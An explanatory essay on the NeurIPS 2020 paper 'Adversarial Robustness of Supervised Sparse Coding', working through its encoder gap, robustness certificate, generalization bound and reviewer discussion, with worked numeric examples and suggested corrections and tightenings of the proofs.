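# "Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding" by Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora

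## The classifier and the encoder gap

*Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (NeurIPS 2020) is about a classifier with two learned parts. An encoder turns an input, such as an image, into a list of features, only a few of which are active, and a linear rule picks a label from those features. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora prove a robustness certificate, which guarantees that no sufficiently small perturbation can change the predicted label of a given input. They also prove a generalization bound, which limits how far the classifier's performance under attack can differ between training data and new data. Both results depend on the encoder gap, a quantity measured on data that indicates how far the inactive features are from becoming active.

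An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier err. Romano, Aberdam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures*, write that a single step along the sign of the loss gradient can fool a convolutional network, and that a perturbation computed against one network often fools others with different designs and training data. Developers can train a classifier on examples of known attacks, but it may still fail against new ones. A proof that covers every perturbation up to a given size avoids this problem. Sulam and colleagues let the adversary add any vector whose Euclidean length is at most ν, the attack budget. On an image of 784 pixels, a perturbation of length 0.28 could change a single pixel by 0.28 or every pixel by 0.01.

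Romano and colleagues, including Sulam, had already proved robustness results for classifiers of this kind. They assumed that each input is an exact combination of a few patterns from a known collection, and they did not analyze how a classifier learns that collection. They acknowledged that these assumptions fail in their own experiments on real images. The encoder gap replaces the assumption about the inputs with a number that can be computed from the trained model and the data.

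### The sparse encoder and the linear rule

The encoder builds each input out of patterns. The patterns, called atoms, are the columns of a matrix D, the dictionary, which has d rows (one for each coordinate of the input) and p columns, each of length 1. Given an input x, the encoder looks for a feature vector z such that Dz, the sum of the atoms weighted by the entries of z, comes close to x while z stays small. Sulam and colleagues use the Lasso, a standard method from statistics, for this:

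φ_D(x) = the z that minimizes ½‖x − Dz‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is half the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values of the features. This penalty grows at the same rate near zero as it does for larger values, so most features end up at exactly zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a coarser reconstruction.

The second part of the classifier has one weight vector for each class. The score of a class is the inner product of its weight vector with φ_D(x), and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The scores are linear in the features but not in x, because different inputs activate different atoms.

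Classical sparse coding fits the dictionary to reconstruct data and ignores labels. Here the dictionary and the class weights are learned together from labelled examples, which is what "supervised" means in the title. Training also penalizes similarity between atoms.

The Lasso problem can have more than one solution, which would leave the features ambiguous. Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, gives an example with five observations and ten variables in which two algorithms return different solutions, one with four active variables and the other with three. All solutions for the same input still have the same reconstruction Dz, and so the same residual x − Dz. Tibshirani also shows that the solution is unique whenever the columns of D are in general position, which rules out special alignments between them. This condition holds with probability one if the entries of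 D come from a continuous distribution.

### How much the atoms overlap

If two atoms are nearly identical, a tiny change in the input can shift weight from one to the other, and the features become unstable. The restricted isometry constant η_s measures this danger for groups of s atoms. It is the smallest number for which

(1 − η_s)‖z‖₂² ≤ ‖Dz‖₂² ≤ (1 + η_s)‖z‖₂²

holds for every z with at most s non-zero entries. At η_s = 0 the dictionary preserves the length of every such vector. As η_s approaches 1, some combination of s atoms may nearly cancel out, so that very different features produce almost the same input. Sulam and colleagues need η_s below 1. The constant can only stay level or grow with s, since a vector with at most s non-zero entries also has at most s + 1.

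*The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property* (2012) proves that computing η_s is NP-hard for general matrices, and that even deciding whether a constant below 1 exists is coNP-complete. Researchers therefore use easily computed upper bounds based on inner products between atoms.

The mutual coherence μ is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. The Babel function B(s) is less crude: it takes one atom and a group of s others, adds up the absolute inner products between the one and the group, and returns the largest total that any choice produces. The three measures are related by

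η_s ≤ B(s − 1) ≤ (s − 1)μ

With a coherence of 0.05, for example, the last expression stays below 1 up to s = 20.

These bounds can be loose. For example, the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.707, 0.707) in the plane have coherence 0.707, and η_2 equals the coherence. For all three atoms together, both bounds are 1.414, but the true η_3 is 1. It can't be lower because three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so some combination of them with coefficients that are not all zero gives zero, and the left-hand inequality then requires η_3 to be at least 1. The same reasoning applies to any group of more than d atoms in d dimensions.

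### The encoder gap

Which atoms become active depends on how well they match the residual r = x − Dφ_D(x), the part of the input that the encoder leaves unexplained. Suppose that a feature is at zero and the encoder raises it slightly. The reconstruction term falls at a rate of |⟨D_i, r⟩|, the absolute inner product of that atom with the residual, while the penalty rises at a rate of λ. The move is worthwhile only if the first rate exceeds the second. For a feature that is already active, the two rates must balance. This gives the optimality conditions of the Lasso, which Tibshirani derives formally:

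- if feature i is active, |⟨D_i, r⟩| = λ;
- if feature i is inactive, |⟨D_i, r⟩| ≤ λ.

The difference λ − |⟨D_i, r⟩| is therefore never negative. It is zero for an active atom, and for an inactive one it is the slack left before the atom reaches the threshold. If an inactive atom has almost no slack, a slight change to the input may activate it.

The encoder gap summarizes these slacks in one number. Sulam and colleagues take the definition from Mehta and Gray (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding*, who called it the s-margin:

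τ_s(x) = max over sets I of p − s atoms of ( min over i in I of λ − |⟨D_i, r⟩| )

The inner minimum is the slack of the atom in the set I that is closest to the threshold. The outer maximum is the largest value of this minimum over all allowed sets. Leaving out the s atoms with the least slack achieves this maximum, so τ_s(x) is the (s + 1)th smallest of the p slacks. For a collection of inputs, the relevant value is the smallest gap of any input in it.

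If an input has k active atoms, then k slacks are zero and τ_s(x) is zero for every s below k. The parameter s can be k or larger. Mehta and Gray explain that a larger s helps when a single inactive atom falls just short of the threshold, which makes the gap at s = k tiny. Raising s by one leaves that atom out of the calculation. This atom may then switch on, and the gap guarantees only that the other inactive atoms are far from doing so.

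If τ_s is positive and η_s is below 1, the solution is also unique. At most s atoms can then be at the threshold, and those atoms are linearly independent, so Tibshirani's condition for uniqueness holds.

For example, let D be the 4×4 identity matrix, so that each atom is one coordinate, and let x = (0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0.05) and λ = 0.3. The Lasso then treats each coordinate separately, moving its value towards zero by 0.3 and stopping if it reaches zero.

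| Atom | Input | Feature | Residual | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The slacks in increasing order are 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.25, so τ_1 = 0, τ_2 = 0.2 and τ_3 = 0.25. To bring the third atom to the threshold, an adversary must raise the third coordinate from 0.1 to 0.3, a perturbation of length 0.2, which equals τ_2. The two are equal only because the atoms do not overlap. In other dictionaries, a perturbation along one atom also changes the features of neighbouring atoms, and therefore the residual.

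### Enlarging the gap, and the price

There are two ways to obtain a larger gap, and each has a cost.

The first is to raise λ. In the example, λ = 0.4 gives the features (0.4, 0.1, 0, 0) and raises τ_2 from 0.2 to 0.3. At λ = 0.6 the features are (0.2, 0, 0, 0) and τ_2 is 0.5, but the second atom has dropped out and the squared reconstruction error has grown from about 0.19 to 0.62. Once λ passes 0.8, every feature is zero. The gap keeps growing, but the linear rule assigns the same scores to every input whose features are all zero. (When atoms overlap, a change in λ also alters the residual, so the gap need not rise by the same amount as λ.) A large gap is therefore useful only if the classifier is still accurate. The authors made the same point to the paper's reviewers by comparing the gap with the margin of a support vector machine, a classical linear classifier. In both cases, the guarantee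 is useful if the model achieves both a low error and a large margin.

The second is to raise s. The gap cannot shrink when s grows, because the definition then excludes more of the atoms near the threshold. The authors told the reviewers that raising s can always make the gap positive. Tibshirani's results show when this is true. If the atoms are in general position, no more than d of them can sit exactly at the threshold. Such a dictionary, if it has more atoms than dimensions, therefore always has a positive gap at s = d, and usually at a much smaller s. The claim can fail when the dictionary has no more atoms than dimensions. In the four-coordinate example with λ = 0.04, all four atoms are active and τ_1, τ_2 and τ_3 are all zero.

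Increasing s also increases η_s. Once s exceeds d, η_s is at least 1 and the theorems no longer apply. The guarantees weaken well before that point. A positive gap is easy to obtain, but the guarantees are useful only if a gap of reasonable size appears at an s for which groups of s atoms are still far from linear dependence.

### Inputs that are nearly sparse

In Appendix A, Sulam and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the gap for inputs of the form x = Dz + v, where z has at most k non-zero entries and v is noise of length at most ν. (Elsewhere, ν denotes the attack budget.) Here k must be at most ⅓(1 + 1/μ), which is seven for a coherence μ of 0.05.

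The argument starts from a theorem in Tropp's *Just Relax* about recovering sparse signals from noisy data. Tropp's later *Corrigendum in "Just Relax"* closes a gap in the proof of that paper's main lemma. *Working Locally Thinking Globally* (2017) restates the theorem and works out constants for it. With λ = 4ν, the encoder activates only atoms that are in the signal, and each feature differs from its true value by less than 7.5ν. The penalty accounts for up to 6ν of this error and the noise for up to 1.5ν. The condition on k is cautious. At a coherence of 0.09, the theorem covers about four non-zero entries in each local stretch of the signal, but in the 2017 paper's simulations the Lasso identified all the right atoms up to about 20.

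From here Appendix A arrives at a gap of at least λ − 7.5μν. The step that leads there, to the paper's equation 11, appears to contain an error. The following check is not in the paper. The residual is D(z − φ_D(x)) + v. For an atom D_i that is not in the signal, the inner product with the first part is a sum of up to k terms, one for each atom in the signal, and each term can be as large as μ × 7.5ν. The inner product with the noise can add up to ν. The total is therefore at most 7.5kμν + ν, whereas the appendix has only 7.5μν: the factor k and the noise term are missing. With both restored and λ = 4ν, the gap for s ≥ k is at least

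4ν − ν − 7.5kμν = ν(3 − 7.5kμ)

which is positive when kμ is below 0.4. With k = 5 and μ = 0.05, this guarantees a gap of 1.125ν, compared with 3.625ν from the printed formula.

The four-coordinate example confirms that the printed formula is wrong. If (0.8, 0.5, 0, 0) is the sparse signal and (0, 0, 0.1, 0.05) is the noise, then ν is about 0.112 and 4ν is about 0.447. The identity matrix has zero coherence, so the formula would put the gap at 0.447. The actual slacks of the two unused atoms are 0.347 and 0.397, which are both below that value but above the corrected bound of 3ν, or about 0.335.

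Despite the error, nearly sparse inputs do have a positive encoder gap, though a smaller one than the appendix states. The condition on k already keeps kμ below 0.4 whenever the coherence is below 0.2, and a more careful argument removes that restriction. It splits the residual into the part that no combination of the k true atoms can explain and the part that remains because the penalty shrinks the features. The first part consists only of noise and contributes at most ν to the inner product with an unused atom. The second contributes at most λ·kμ / (1 − (k − 1)μ), which the condition on k limits to λ/2, or 2ν. The inner product is therefore at most 3ν, while the threshold is 4ν, so the gap is at least ν for every k that the theorem allows.

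### The choice of model

Few deployed image classifiers solve a Lasso problem for each input, so it is unclear how useful a theorem about such a classifier is. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (2020), Reviewer 2 doubted that sparsity-promoting encoders "are the right models to be studying", but granted that they are more complex than linear classifiers. Reviewer 3 asked what happens if the data do not fit a dictionary of weakly correlated atoms.

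Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora replied to reviewers that theirs was a first attempt to analyse learned, non-linear representations that depend on the data, and that sparsity is common in practice. For example, engineers often penalize the absolute size of network weights, and the JPEG-2000 image format relies on weakly correlated atoms to represent images sparsely. They also said that an ordinary network with two hidden layers was hard to treat directly because nobody knew which property of the data would play the role of the encoder gap. They told Reviewer 3 that they need only η_s < 1, which they considered a mild condition. That is fair for small s but much less so as s approaches d.

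Reviewer 2 accepted sparse coding as a first step towards more general networks and raised the score from 5 to 6, marginally above the acceptance threshold. According to the NeurIPS meta-review, the area chair recommended the paper, relying mostly on Reviewers 2 and 3 and on personal expertise.

Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora's answer justifies the model better as a starting point than as a stand-in for the networks people use. Romano and colleagues offer some support for the wider relevance of sparse encoders. They build on earlier work showing that a layer of a convolutional network performs a rough version of sparse encoding by taking inner products with a set of patterns, subtracting a threshold and setting negative results to zero. But they also found that networks that solve the Lasso problem at each layer were more robust to attacks than ordinary feed-forward ones, both in theoretical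 bounds and in tests on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs). A guarantee for the Lasso encoder therefore does not automatically apply to an ordinary feed-forward network.

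## The robustness certificate and its proof

The certificate combines two properties of an input: its encoder gap τ_s and its margin. The margin ρ is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is positive when the classifier labels the input correctly. Theorem 5.1 of *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* states that, if ρ is positive and η_s is below 1, the predicted label stays the same for every perturbation of length up to

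min{ τ_s(x)/2, ρ√(1 − η_s)/c_W }

where c_W is the largest Euclidean distance between the weight vectors of any two classes.

The two terms correspond to two ways an attack could succeed. A perturbation could activate atoms that the encoder did not use before. If it is shorter than half the gap, p − s of the atoms stay inactive, and only the other s features can change. A perturbation could also change those s features enough to give another class the highest score. The second term limits this. It grows with the margin and shrinks as η_s approaches 1 or as the class weights move further apart. Multiplying all the class weights by the same number does not change the term, because ρ and c_W scale by the same factor.

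In the four-coordinate example, suppose the classifier has two classes with weight vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). The features of x are (0.5, 0.2, 0, 0), so the scores are 0.5 and 0.2 and the margin is 0.3. The distance between the weight vectors is √2 and η_s is zero, so the second term is 0.3/√2, or about 0.212. The gap is 0.2 at s = 2 and 0.25 at s = 3, so the first term is 0.1 and 0.125 respectively. The theorem certifies a radius of 0.125, at s = 3.

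The true radius is larger. The shortest perturbation that makes the two scores equal lowers the first coordinate by 0.15 and raises the second by 0.15, so its length is 0.212. The theorem certifies about three-fifths of that distance.

### The proof in four steps

The proof bounds how much a perturbation v, of length at most ν, can change the reconstruction, then the set of active atoms, then the features, and finally the classifier's scores.

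**The reconstruction moves by at most ν (Lemma B.5).** Let Δ be the change in the reconstruction, Dφ_D(x + v) − Dφ_D(x). Since φ_D(x) minimizes the Lasso cost for x, no step from it towards φ_D(x + v) can lower that cost. The same holds for φ_D(x + v) and the perturbed input. Sulam and colleagues write both facts as inequalities and combine them. The penalty terms cancel, which leaves

‖Δ‖₂² ≤ ⟨Δ, v⟩ ≤ ‖Δ‖₂ · ν

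The second inequality holds because an inner product never exceeds the product of the two vectors' lengths. Dividing by ‖Δ‖₂ gives ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ ν. This step works for any dictionary and requires no gap, but it alone does not control the features, because some atoms may almost cancel.

**The inactive atoms stay inactive (Corollary C.2).** Each of the p − s atoms with the most slack has an absolute inner product with the residual of at most λ − τ_s. The perturbation changes the residual by adding v to the input and shifting the reconstruction by Δ. Both vectors have length at most ν and every atom has length 1, so the absolute inner product can rise by at most 2ν. If τ_s exceeds 2ν, the absolute inner product remains below λ and the atom stays inactive.

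**The features move by at most ν/√(1 − η_s) (Lemma 5.2).** The feature vectors before and after the attack are both zero on those p − s atoms, so their difference has at most s non-zero entries. The restricted isometry inequality therefore applies to it:

(1 − η_s)‖φ_D(x + v) − φ_D(x)‖₂² ≤ ‖Δ‖₂² ≤ ν²

This step of the proof depends on the gap. Without the gap, the difference could involve more than s atoms, and η_s would not apply to it.

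The lead of the correct class y over another class j is the inner product of W_y − W_j with the features. When the features move, this lead falls by at most the length of W_y − W_j times the distance they move. That product is at most c_W · ν/√(1 − η_s), so class y keeps the highest score if this bound is less than the margin ρ.

The same argument works for a misclassified input if the lead of the predicted class replaces ρ, but it then guarantees that the predicted label will stay wrong.

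### Computing a certified radius

Because η_s is intractable to compute in general, Corollary 5.3 replaces it with the Babel function B(s − 1), which is never smaller. The resulting radius is valid but may be shorter. Any s gives a valid certificate, so Sulam and colleagues use the best one for each input:

ν(x) = max over s of min{ τ_s(x)/2, ρ√(1 − B(s − 1))/c_W }

Increasing s raises the first term and lowers the second, which falls faster as s grows. For example, suppose that ρ/c_W is 0.2, the coherence μ is 0.05, and we replace the Babel function with (s − 1)μ. The second term is then 0.179 at s = 5, 0.148 at s = 10, 0.110 at s = 15, 0.045 at s = 20 and zero at s = 21.

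The calculation takes little compute. Each input requires one Lasso solution and a sorted list of slacks, and the Babel function depends only on the dictionary. However, the Lasso solution must be exact, because the gap is defined through the optimality conditions. Sulam and colleagues use an iterative algorithm to find the active atoms and then solve for their coefficients analytically. The guarantee also assumes that the perturbed input is encoded exactly.

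No slack can exceed λ, so no certified radius can exceed λ/2. This ceiling is 0.1 and 0.15 for the two models that the authors trained on MNIST, with λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.3. A larger λ raises the ceiling but eventually reduces the margin, as the four-coordinate example shows:

| λ | First two features | Half the gap (s = 3) | Margin term | Certified radius | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.212 | 0.125 | 0.212 |
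| 0.4 | 0.4, 0.1 | 0.175 | 0.212 | 0.175 | 0.212 |
| 0.5 | 0.3, 0 | 0.225 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| 0.6 | 0.2, 0 | 0.275 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1, 0 | 0.325 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.1 |

Up to λ = 0.5, the penalty reduces both features equally, so the margin stays at 0.3 while the gap grows. Beyond that, the second feature is zero and only the first shrinks.

The theorem's wording is slightly flawed because it includes perturbations whose length equals the bound, while the proof covers only shorter ones. In the row for λ = 0.5, the perturbation (−0.15, 0.15, 0, 0) has exactly this length and gives both classes a score of 0.15, so the label depends on how the classifier breaks ties.

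### A gap of ν is enough

The requirement that τ_s exceed 2ν is stricter than necessary. The proof adds the effect of v on the residual to the effect of Δ as if both could push in the same direction at full strength. They cannot. The residual changes by v − Δ, and the inequality ‖Δ‖₂² ≤ ⟨Δ, v⟩ from the proof of Lemma B.5 gives

‖v − Δ‖₂² = ‖v‖₂² − 2⟨Δ, v⟩ + ‖Δ‖₂² ≤ ν² − ‖Δ‖₂²

The residual therefore changes by at most ν, and so does its inner product with any atom. A gap above ν is enough to keep the p − s atoms inactive. The first term of the certificate becomes τ_s instead of τ_s/2, and the ceiling rises from λ/2 to λ.

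Sulam and colleagues do not make this improvement, but it follows from known results about the Lasso. In *Degrees of freedom in lasso problems*, Tibshirani and Taylor (2011) prove that the Lasso residual is the projection of the input onto a convex set, meaning the closest point in that set. The set contains all vectors whose inner product with every atom lies between −λ and λ. They also prove a lemma that projecting two points onto a closed convex set never increases the distance between them, so if the input moves by ν, the residual moves by no more than ν. The lemma gives the same bound for the difference between a point and its projection, which here is the reconstruction, so it also yields Lemma B.5.

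Other researchers had already used this geometry to prove that features stay inactive. To solve large Lasso problems faster, Wang, Wonka and Ye (2012), in *Lasso Screening Rules via Dual Polytope Projection*, use the solution at one value of λ to identify features that must be zero at another, and remove them before solving the new problem. In their setting the penalty changes and the input stays fixed, but the reasoning is the same. A rescaled residual is a projection, so it can move only a limited distance, and an atom with enough slack cannot reach the threshold. The rule now appears in textbooks such as *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026). Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, likewise use the full distance to the threshold, without halving it, when they extend the certificate to layers of a neural network.

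With this change, the certificate for the four-coordinate example at λ = 0.3 becomes min{0.25, 0.212} = 0.212, which equals the true radius. No weaker condition on the gap would be enough in general, because in this example a perturbation of length τ_2 brings the third atom to its threshold.

### When the gap is unnecessary

For some dictionaries, the features are stable without any gap. Suppose that the atoms are linearly independent, so that D has full column rank. As Tibshirani and Taylor note, this requires at least as many dimensions as atoms (p ≤ d), and it makes the Lasso solution unique. The smallest singular value of D, written σ, is then positive, and ‖Dz‖₂ ≥ σ‖z‖₂ holds for every z. Since the reconstruction moves by at most ν, the features move by at most ν/σ, whichever atoms become active. The label is therefore safe for every perturbation shorter than

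ρσ/c_W

This bound, which is not in the paper, does not contain τ_s or s, and λ does not cap it. In the four-coordinate example σ is 1, so the bound is again exact.

The gap matters most for overcomplete dictionaries, which have more atoms than dimensions. Some nontrivial combination of their atoms always sums to zero, so no positive σ exists. The paper's synthetic dictionary is overcomplete, with 120 atoms in 100 dimensions. Its MNIST model has only 256 atoms for images of 784 pixels, and the training penalty pushes those atoms towards being orthogonal. If they are linearly independent, the λ/2 ceiling comes from the method of proof, not from a limit on the model's robustness.

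Linear independence alone may not give a useful radius. Two atoms with an inner product of 0.995 are independent, but their smallest singular value is about 0.07, so the features could move 14 times as far as the input. The gap can help by ensuring that one of the two atoms stays inactive.

This suggests a way to combine the two arguments. For a given input, the s atoms that may become active are known: they are the ones with the least slack. Let σ_S be the smallest singular value of the matrix formed by these s columns alone. If τ_s exceeds ν, the features before and after the attack use only these columns, so they differ by at most ν/σ_S. This gives the radius

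max over s of min{ τ_s(x), ρσ_S/c_W }

The radius based on σ_S is never smaller than the one from Corollary 5.3, because σ_S is at least √(1 − η_s). It is also practical to compute. Finding σ_S requires a standard matrix calculation for one group of atoms, whereas η_s is intractable because it covers every possible group of s atoms.

### Comparison with Romano and colleagues

Sulam and colleagues write that their certificate mirrors the analysis by Romano and colleagues, who start from an input that is an exact combination of at most k atoms. (In the convolutional version, k limits the number of atoms in each local stretch of the signal.) An adversary adds noise of length at most ν, and the encoder looks for the sparsest features whose reconstruction lies within ν of the noisy input. The true features and the recovered ones both meet this condition, so their reconstructions differ by at most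 2ν. The difference between the two feature vectors has at most 2k non-zero entries, and the restricted isometry inequality bounds its length by 2ν/√(1 − η_2k). The final step, from features to scores, is the same as in Theorem 5.1 and uses the same constant c_W under another name. In the present notation, the label is safe if

ν < ρ√(1 − η_2k)/(2c_W)

where ρ is now the smallest margin over all the data. This argument needs no encoder gap, because the assumption about the input and the choice of encoder already limit the number of atoms involved. Theorem 5.1 obtains that limit from the gap instead.

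That result is for an idealized encoder. For the Lasso encoder and two classes, Romano and colleagues assume the same conditions as the recovery theorem for nearly sparse inputs, with the same limit on k and with λ = 4ν. They guarantee the label if ν is below ρ/(7.5k‖w‖₂), where w is the difference between the two class weight vectors. For the exactly sparse input (0.8, 0.5, 0, 0) in the four-coordinate example, k is 2, ρ is 0.3 and ‖w‖₂ is √2, so their guarantee holds for ν below about 0.014. Theorem 5.1 with λ = 0.3 certifies a radius of 0.15, and the true radius is 0.212.

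The example exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the constant 7.5 has to work for every dictionary that meets the coherence condition and so is pessimistic for orthogonal atoms. But λ in the earlier result also depends on the size of the attack, so defending against a stronger adversary means changing the encoder, whereas Theorem 5.1 applies to the trained encoder as it is.

The earlier analysis also has the advantage of covering every input in advance, if its assumptions about the data hold. Theorem 5.1 covers one input at a time and requires computing that input's gap and margin first. Romano and colleagues point out that a classifier can be right even if noise changes which atoms are active. Theorem 5.1 also allows for this, since any of the s atoms outside the protected set may switch on or off.

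### The objection about correlated atoms

Reviewer 3's objection about weakly correlated atoms involves both the data and the dictionary. The authors defended the condition η_s < 1 and added that their training penalty keeps the correlations low in practice. In the published reviews, the reviewer considered the concerns addressed and recommended acceptance.

Theorem 5.1 makes no assumption about how well the dictionary represents an input, and the correlation between atoms depends only on the dictionary. If the fit is poor, the residual may match some unused atoms closely, which makes the gap small, or the features may separate the classes badly, which makes the margin small. In either case the certified radius is smaller but still correct.

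The concern about the dictionary is stronger. The computable certificate in Corollary 5.3 requires B(s − 1) < 1, which can be much stricter than η_s < 1. Even η_s < 1 excludes some dictionaries for which the argument works. For example, three atoms in three dimensions might have an inner product of 0.5 between each pair. Adding all three with equal weights gives twice the squared length that orthogonal atoms would, so η_3 = 1 and the theorem does not apply at s = 3. But the proof uses only the lower half of the restricted isometry inequality, which prevents atoms from cancelling out. The smallest singular value of these three atoms is 0.707, so the features can move at most 1.41 times as far as the input. Replacing η_s with σ_S therefore answers part of the reviewer's objection, because it allows strongly correlated atoms as long as no combination of the s relevant ones comes close to zero.

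## The generalization bound and its extension to neural networks

While the certificate applies to one input at a time, Theorem 4.1 of *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* bounds the generalization gap, which is the difference between a classifier's performance under attack on the training sample and on the whole population.

### Robust risk

A loss function ℓ(y, f(x)) sets the penalty for the prediction f(x) when the correct label is y. The robust loss is the largest penalty that an adversary can cause within the attack budget:

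max over ‖v‖₂ ≤ ν of ℓ(y, f(x + v))

The robust risk, R̃(f), is the expected value of this quantity over the population, and the empirical robust risk, R̃_S(f), is its average over the m examples in the sample. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the robust risk is the share of inputs for which some allowed perturbation produces a wrong label.

The theorem requires a smoother loss, with values between 0 and b, that changes by at most L times the change in the score. The score is a single number, f(x) = ⟨w, φ_D(x)⟩, which covers regression and two-class classification. The weight vector w has length at most B, and all inputs have length at most 1.

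### The statement

Let τ* be the smallest encoder gap of any input in the sample. If τ* exceeds 2ν and the sample is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the generalization gap |R̃_S(f) − R̃(f)| is at most the sum of three terms:

- the capacity term, b · √( ( log(4/δ) + p log B + N log(3m / (2λ(1 − η_s))) ) / m ), where N = (d + 1)p is the number of parameters;
- the held-out term, b · √( (2 log(m/2) + 2 log(2/δ)) / m );
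- the sensitivity term, 12(1 + ν)² L B √s / m.

The sample is large enough if

m > λ(1 − η_s) K / (τ* − 2ν)², where K = ( 2 + (1 + ν)/λ + 5(1 + ν)/√λ )²

In the bound itself, the attack budget ν appears only in the sensitivity term, which shrinks as 1/m. The other two terms shrink roughly as 1/√m, so they dominate for large samples. A stronger adversary mainly affects the conditions under which the bound holds, because the required sample size grows without limit as 2ν approaches τ*.

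### A finite grid of classifiers

The proof needs a bound that holds for every classifier that training might return, because training chooses the classifier to fit the same examples on which the average loss is measured. For a classifier fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality would be enough. Its robust losses on m independent examples are independent and lie between 0 and b, so the probability that their average differs from the expected value by more than t is at most 2exp(−2mt²/b²).

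There are infinitely many pairs (D, w) of a dictionary and a weight vector, so Sulam and colleagues cover the set of pairs with a finite grid. Every pair lies within ε of some grid point. The grid needs at most (3/ε)^((d+1)p) · B^p points, where (d + 1)p is the number of parameters (dp dictionary entries and p weights). By the union bound, the chance that Hoeffding's inequality fails somewhere on the grid is at most the sum of the chances at the individual points. A larger grid therefore requires a larger t, but t grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of points, which gives the capacity term.

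### Nearby dictionaries give nearby features

The trained classifier usually lies between grid points, so the proof must compare it with the nearest grid point. An adversary might use different perturbations against these two classifiers, but the difference between two maxima never exceeds the maximum of the difference, so comparing both classifiers on the same perturbed input is enough.

Lemma 4.2 makes this comparison for the features. If D − D′ stretches no vector by a factor of more than ε, and ε is at most 2λ/(1 + ν)², then every perturbation v within the budget satisfies

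‖φ_D(x + v) − φ_D′(x + v)‖₂ ≤ 3√s (1 + ν)² ε / (2λ(1 − η_s))

provided that

τ_s(x) > 2ν + √ε · ( 2 + (1 + ν)/λ + 5(1 + ν)/√λ )

The printed lemma has 2(1 + ν)/λ in place of (1 + ν)/λ, but its proof and Theorem 4.1 use the smaller value. The condition involves the gap of the clean input, so checking it does not require running an attack.

The proof of the lemma first compares the minimum Lasso costs for the two dictionaries. Features optimal for one dictionary are nearly optimal for the other, so these costs differ by an amount of order ε. Because the squared error is strongly convex in the reconstruction, two reconstructions with nearly minimal cost must be close together. Sulam and colleagues bound the squared distance between them by 25ε(1 + ν)²/λ, so the distance is of order √ε.

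The attack can therefore raise an atom's inner product with the residual by up to 2ν, and the change of dictionary can raise it by a further amount of order √ε. If the gap exceeds the sum of the two, the same p − s atoms stay inactive under both dictionaries, so both feature vectors use only the remaining s atoms. Since η_s is below 1, an argument from Mehta and Gray then shows that the features differ by an amount proportional to ε, which is much smaller than √ε.

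The factor (1 + ν)² comes from a bound on the size of the features. If every feature is zero, the sparse coding objective equals half the squared length of the perturbed input, which is at most ½(1 + ν)². The optimal features cannot give a larger value, so their absolute values add up to at most (1 + ν)²/(2λ).

Sulam and colleagues then choose ε = λ(1 − η_s)/m. With this choice, the trained classifier and its grid point differ by order 1/m, which gives the sensitivity term. The lemma's condition on the gap sets the minimum sample size.

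### Inputs with a smaller gap

Lemma 4.2 requires a large gap at x, but some inputs outside the sample may have a gap below τ*. For those inputs, the proof assumes the worst possible difference in loss, b, so it must bound how likely they are.

Sulam and colleagues split the sample in half. They learn the dictionary on one half and measure its gaps on the other, held-out half, where the gaps are independent of one another. No held-out input has a gap below τ*, because τ* is the minimum over both halves. A standard result on the convergence of empirical distributions bounds the share of the population with a gap below τ*. With 30,000 held-out inputs and δ = 0.05, this share is at most 2.2%.

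A more direct calculation gives a much smaller figure. If a share q of the population had gaps below the smallest held-out gap, the chance that none of the 30,000 held-out inputs came from that share would be at most (1 − q)^30,000. At the same confidence, q is at most about 0.012%. The held-out term could therefore shrink in proportion to 1/m, like the sensitivity term.

The theorem is stated for any hypothesis that achieves the gap, but with the data split, this step of the proof works only for a dictionary chosen without the held-out half. Sulam and colleagues write that they would prefer to use all the data for learning, and leave this to future work.

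The theorem also applies only to classifiers that achieve the gap, and it does not show that training will find one. The training objective penalizes errors, similarity between atoms and large class weights, but it does not include the gap. Sulam and colleagues report that training still produced classifiers with useful gaps, but say they have no theoretical explanation for this.

### The bound at the size of MNIST

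The table gives the values of the three terms for the paper's MNIST model with λ = 0.2 (d = 784, p = 256) and all m = 60,000 training images. The assumed values are η_s = 0.5, ν = 0.02, s = 20, B = 1 and δ = 0.05.

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Capacity | 6.8b |
| Held-out | 0.022b |
| Sensitivity | 0.0009L |

The losses lie between 0 and b, so the generalization gap cannot exceed b, and a bound of 6.8b is vacuous. The bound is this large because the model has 200,960 parameters, more than three for each image. The proof drops a factor of 2 in the denominator when it simplifies the capacity term, but restoring it lowers the bound only to about 4.9b. The capacity term as stated falls to b at about 3.6 million examples and to 0.1b at about 455 million.

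The minimum sample size is much easier to meet. If τ* is 0.1, it is about 9,500. It rises steeply with the attack budget, though part of this rise comes from the requirement that the gap exceed 2ν. The earlier argument that a gap above ν is enough also works inside Lemma 4.2. It replaces τ* − 2ν with τ* − ν in the sample size:

| ν | Minimum sample as stated | Minimum sample with τ* − ν |
|---|---|---|
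| 0 | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| 0.02 | 9,500 | 5,350 |
| 0.04 | 88,600 | 9,850 |
| 0.05 | none is enough | 14,400 |

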